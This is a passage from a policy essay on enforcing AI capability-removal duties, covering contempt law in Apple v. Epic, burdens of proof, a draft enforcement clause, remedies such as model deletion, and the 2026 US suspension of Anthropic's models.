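Much of the evidence against Apple came from its own documents. The judge suspected that Apple had invented its justifications afterwards, and ordered it to produce its records of how it made the decision. Apple said it had based the commission on a consultant's report, but the report was dated January 2024, and Apple appears from its records to have chosen the rate in July 2023. Apple also claimed that some presentations were confidential legal advice, but the courts rejected this because the presentations were mainly about revenue. An AI regulator should likewise be able to demand a developer's records of why it chose one removal method over another, and the presence of lawyers at the meetings wouldn't by itself make those records confidential.

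The Ninth Circuit did not accept the whole penalty because it found the total ban on commissions too broad for civil contempt, which is supposed to make a party comply, not punish it. It sent the question back to the judge for either a narrower change to the order or a sanction that Apple could end by complying, according to IPWatchdog's *High Court Grants Cert in Apple's Challenge to Ninth Circuit Contempt Ruling* (2026). Under the same approach, a court could fine an AI developer daily until it removed the capability, but might not be able to ban the model permanently.

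The Supreme Court agreed in June 2026 to hear the case, as *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026). It will decide whether a court may base contempt on an order's "spirit" when the order does not mention the conduct, or must find a breach of an order that "clearly and unambiguously proscribes the precise conduct at issue". Justice Kagan refused in August to pause the trial court proceedings, and the Supreme Court will hear argument on 11 January 2027. As of early December 2026, the Ninth Circuit's ruling remains in force, but the Supreme Court may overturn it.

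Apple (2026) relies on the appeals court's admission that the order's text "does not address commissions at all". The think tank AEI supports a test based on the order's text, because contempt is a grave finding and a company should have notice of what would put it in contempt. AEI describes the Ninth Circuit as the only circuit that allows contempt for breaching an order's spirit. That seems too simple, since the Ninth Circuit took the idea from an earlier Second Circuit decision and quoted a Seventh Circuit warning that orders read too literally would "spring loopholes".

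Epic argues that Apple's test would lead to "a never-ending game of whack-a-mole" (Law360, *'No Fair Ground Of Doubt'*). A coalition of 32 states and the District of Columbia supports the contempt ruling, as do companies including Spotify and Microsoft (Levytam, *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*, 2026). The federal government backs neither side, but in its brief it rejects "spirit" as the standard (AppleInsider, *Amicus briefs show strong support of Apple's arguments*, 2026).

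A victory for Apple would directly affect court orders like the one against Rite Aid. It would matter less to a regulator that fines companies under its own statute, but developers would surely repeat the argument about notice.

The draft duty is in a better position than the order against Apple because its text states its purpose and the ban on material advantages. A developer that keeps such an advantage breaches the letter of clause 2. But a court that required an order to name "the precise conduct" might still find clauses 2 and 6 too general to support contempt. The sixty-day decision would help here too, because it would name the method or model in question, and a developer that ignored it could hardly plead lack of notice. The drawback is that each new arrangement would be safe from contempt until the regulator had ruled on it, which is the game of whack-a-mole that Epic describes,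 though with a time limit on each round.

### What the developer knew

In American contempt law, a company's sincere belief is mostly irrelevant. Under the test the Ninth Circuit applied, an honest but unreasonable belief is no excuse, though a company can avoid contempt if it acted in good faith on a reasonable reading of the order. The penalty under the economic substance doctrine is stricter, because even a reasonable and honest belief is no defence.

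The developer's state of mind should affect the fine under a removal order, but not the duty to repair or withdraw the model.

| What the developer did | Example | Consequence beyond repair |
|---|---|---|
| Took care and reported the failure | It tried suitable methods and told the regulator that further training restored the ability | No fine |
| Was careless | It never checked whether further training would restore the ability | A moderate fine |
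| Avoided the duty knowingly | It chose refusal training because it expected the ability to survive | A fine of several times the gain |
| Lied | It swore that there was no successor model when there was | The same fine, and prosecution |

A developer that suspects its method is weak could exploit this scale by not running a recovery test and later pleading carelessness. If its engineers raised the suspicion and managers stopped the test, the regulator should treat the developer as if it had known the result. Proving that this happened depends on internal messages, as it did with Apple.

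### Who has to prove what

The developer knows what it trained, copied and deleted, so it makes sense for it to prove those things. It can't reasonably be required to prove that an ability is completely absent, because no number of failed attempts to elicit the ability can establish that. It should have to show that it searched for the listed data, declared every successor model, kept its records and passed the scheduled tests. If it destroyed a checkpoint that it had a duty to preserve, the regulator should be able to assume that the checkpoint would have been evidence against it.

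A regulator that accuses a developer of avoidance should have to prove it. Otherwise, the developer would have to explain every ordinary step of its business, from licensing a model to compressing one.

Under a hazard mandate, a failed recovery test proves a breach, because the draft duty forbids supplying a model that exceeds the limit within the recovery budget. The same result is only evidence of a breach under a data mandate, because a model may relearn a skill quickly using general features it learned from lawful data, as some retrained models do.

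Suppose that 30% of treated models still hold a material advantage from the listed data. A recovery test catches 90% of those and wrongly fails 10% of the others. Among all treated models, 27% fail because they retain the advantage and 7% fail by mistake, so a model that fails has a 79% chance of really retaining it:

0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07) ≈ 0.79

Most civil cases require proof that a claim is more likely true than not, and 79% easily meets that standard. Contempt requires "clear and convincing" evidence, a stricter standard that 79% might not meet. A failed test could therefore justify a presumption that the developer must repair the model, unless the developer proves that the advantage came from elsewhere, for example by showing that reference models recover just as fast. The regulator should need further evidence to impose a heavy fine.

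The 79% figure depends on the assumption that 30% of treated models retain the advantage. If only 5% did, just 32% of failed tests would reflect a real breach, and the presumption would be unfair. The 30% assumption looks modest given how often today's removal methods leave a skill recoverable, but a regulator should review the presumption as methods improve.

### A draft enforcement clause

The following would become clause 8 of the draft duty.

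8. Enforcement
   - Disputes: If the regulator disputes that a model complies, it must issue a reasoned decision within sixty days. The developer may appeal to a court. Under a hazard mandate, the regulator may suspend supply of the model in the meantime.
   - Proof: The developer must prove that it has done what clause 7 requires of it. The regulator must prove any breach of clause 2 or 6. Under a data mandate, if a treated model recovers a skill much faster than the reference model, the regulator may presume a breach and order repair, unless the developer proves that the skill has another source.
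   - State of mind: The developer must repair or withdraw a model that breaches this order, whatever it knew or intended.
   - Fines: The regulator may not fine a developer for a failure that it took care to avoid and reported promptly. It may fine other breaches up to ten times the gain, and may add a daily fine for disobeying a decision. A parent company is liable for its subsidiary's fines.
   - Choice of remedy: Of the remedies likely to achieve clause 1, the regulator must choose the one that does least harm to other people.

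The multiple of ten comes from the developer's 10% chance of losing. A court would need to estimate the developer's gain, and the two sides' estimates could differ widely. The amount the developer saved by not retraining would at least provide a minimum, which an auditor could calculate from its records.

### Five remedies compared

The word "likely" in the last part of the clause does a lot of work, because the gentlest remedies are also the least certain.

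| Remedy | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retesting | The regulator doubts a result | The model stays the same |
| Retraining without the listed data | A data mandate, where the rest of the data is lawful | It costs a new training run, and a hazardous ability may come back from other data |
| Restricted access | An ability that vetted users need | The weights keep the ability |
| Withdrawal from the market | An urgent danger | The developer still has the model and may use it internally |
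| Deletion | A model that owes most of its value to unlawful data, or is too dangerous to store | Harmless uses end too, and copies elsewhere may survive |

Two American legal scholars think regulators have ordered deletion too readily. Margot Kaminski reviewed both their articles for the online journal Jotwell in 2025. Christina Lee's *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* argues that the FTC has been using "two distinct remedies that happen to share the same mechanics". One takes back the benefit of unlawful data. The other, which Lee sees in the Rite Aid case, resembles a product recall and protects the public from a harmful system even if nobody did anything wrong in building it. These remedies roughly correspond to data mandates and hazard mandates.

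Product recalls usually escalate, from warning labels and minor repairs up to stopping production and refunding customers. Lee argues that this escalation balances a product's danger against its usefulness, whereas deletion starts with the most severe remedy.

Lee also objects that deletion often punishes the wrong companies. Different companies may collect the data, train the base model, fine-tune it and build products on it. Deleting the base model can ruin innocent businesses that depend on it, while the company that misused the data loses nothing. The OkCupid case fits this objection well, since OkCupid had broken its promise to users but Clarifai had the models. Lee accepts that deletion may be right if the offence is egregious or the potential harm is great.

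Daniel Wilf-Townsend's *The Deletion Remedy* focuses on whether deletion is proportionate. The FTC's orders amount to what Wilf-Townsend calls a "no bad bytes" rule, under which one unlawful part of the training data is enough to require deleting the whole model. The paper instead proposes first asking how much of the model's value came from that data. If little of it did, deletion might still be right, depending on how blameworthy the company was, what each side would suffer, and whether fine-tuning, unlearning or filtering would do instead.

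Suppose the model in the opening example is worth €2 billion, so the €40 million advantage from the unlawful data is 2% of its value. Deletion would then cost the developer up to ten times the €200 million needed for deterrence, though the loss would be smaller if the developer could retrain without the data. For a face recognition model built almost entirely on unlawful photos, the gain would nearly equal the model's value, and deletion would be proportionate.

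Kaminski replies that putting a value on the data could undo one of deletion's main benefits, that nobody has to price a privacy harm. The objection is serious because retained influence is hard to measure and value is even harder. But a rough estimate may be enough, since a court can tell 2% from 90% without settling whether the true figure is 2% or 4%.

Among the gentler alternatives on Wilf-Townsend's list, fine-tuning and filtering can leave the whole advantage in the weights, and unlearning often fails to last. A court that chose one of them because it was less drastic might in practice provide no remedy. If the developer promises to unlearn, the court should order the audit at the same time and decide in advance what happens if the model fails it.

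Kaminski adds history that helps explain the FTC's enthusiasm for deletion. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that the main statute the agency had relied on to recover companies' profits didn't allow it to do so, and the agency ordered deletion more often afterwards. Wilf-Townsend argues that deletion survived the ruling because it controls future conduct and isn't a payment. If so, the FTC sometimes ordered deletion because it couldn't collect money, and a regulator with adequate powers to fine would need deletion less often.

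### Taking a model away quickly

The fastest recent intervention was a suspension of access rather than a fine or deletion. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Stan (2026) explains in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic had no reliable way to tell foreign users from American ones in real time, so it had to disable both models for everyone. The government relied on export controls and cited a reported jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards). Anthropic complied but called the action disproportionate and warned that the same standard would stop every leading developer from releasing models.

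Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The episode shows that a government can get a hosted model off the market within hours. But the order concerned access and didn't require Anthropic to remove anything from the weights. It also wouldn't have worked on a model whose weights were already public.

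Anthropic has since proposed a slower procedure that goes through the courts. In a letter to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, dated 15 October, the company argued that governments should be able to seek a court order against any model that a review had found seriously dangerous. According to *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky models* (Stanciuc, 2026), independent evaluators would report to the state's attorney general, who could go to court over a near-term risk of catastrophic harm. The court could stop a model's release, its use inside the company or further work on it. Developers would pay for outside auditors through a state-run fund, not directly.

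In recommendations sent to Newsom five days later, OpenAI supported shutdown controls and auditors inside companies but not court orders to block models. Anthropic cautioned that a law focused only on shutting models down could give false comfort, and preferred narrower steps such as switching off one AI agent or one customer's access.

The proposal has merits, although a company that had to take down two products under an export control directive in June has an interest in getting a hearing before a judge. A judge would check the regulator's discretion, and an order against internal use would cover what withdrawal from the market does not. But court proceedings can be too slow, since a developer can publish a model's weights while lawyers are still preparing their arguments. A court would need the power to freeze the model for a few days on preliminary evidence. The proposal also wouldn't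 help with most data mandates, because a developer that keeps an unfair advantage in mathematics poses no near-term risk of catastrophe.
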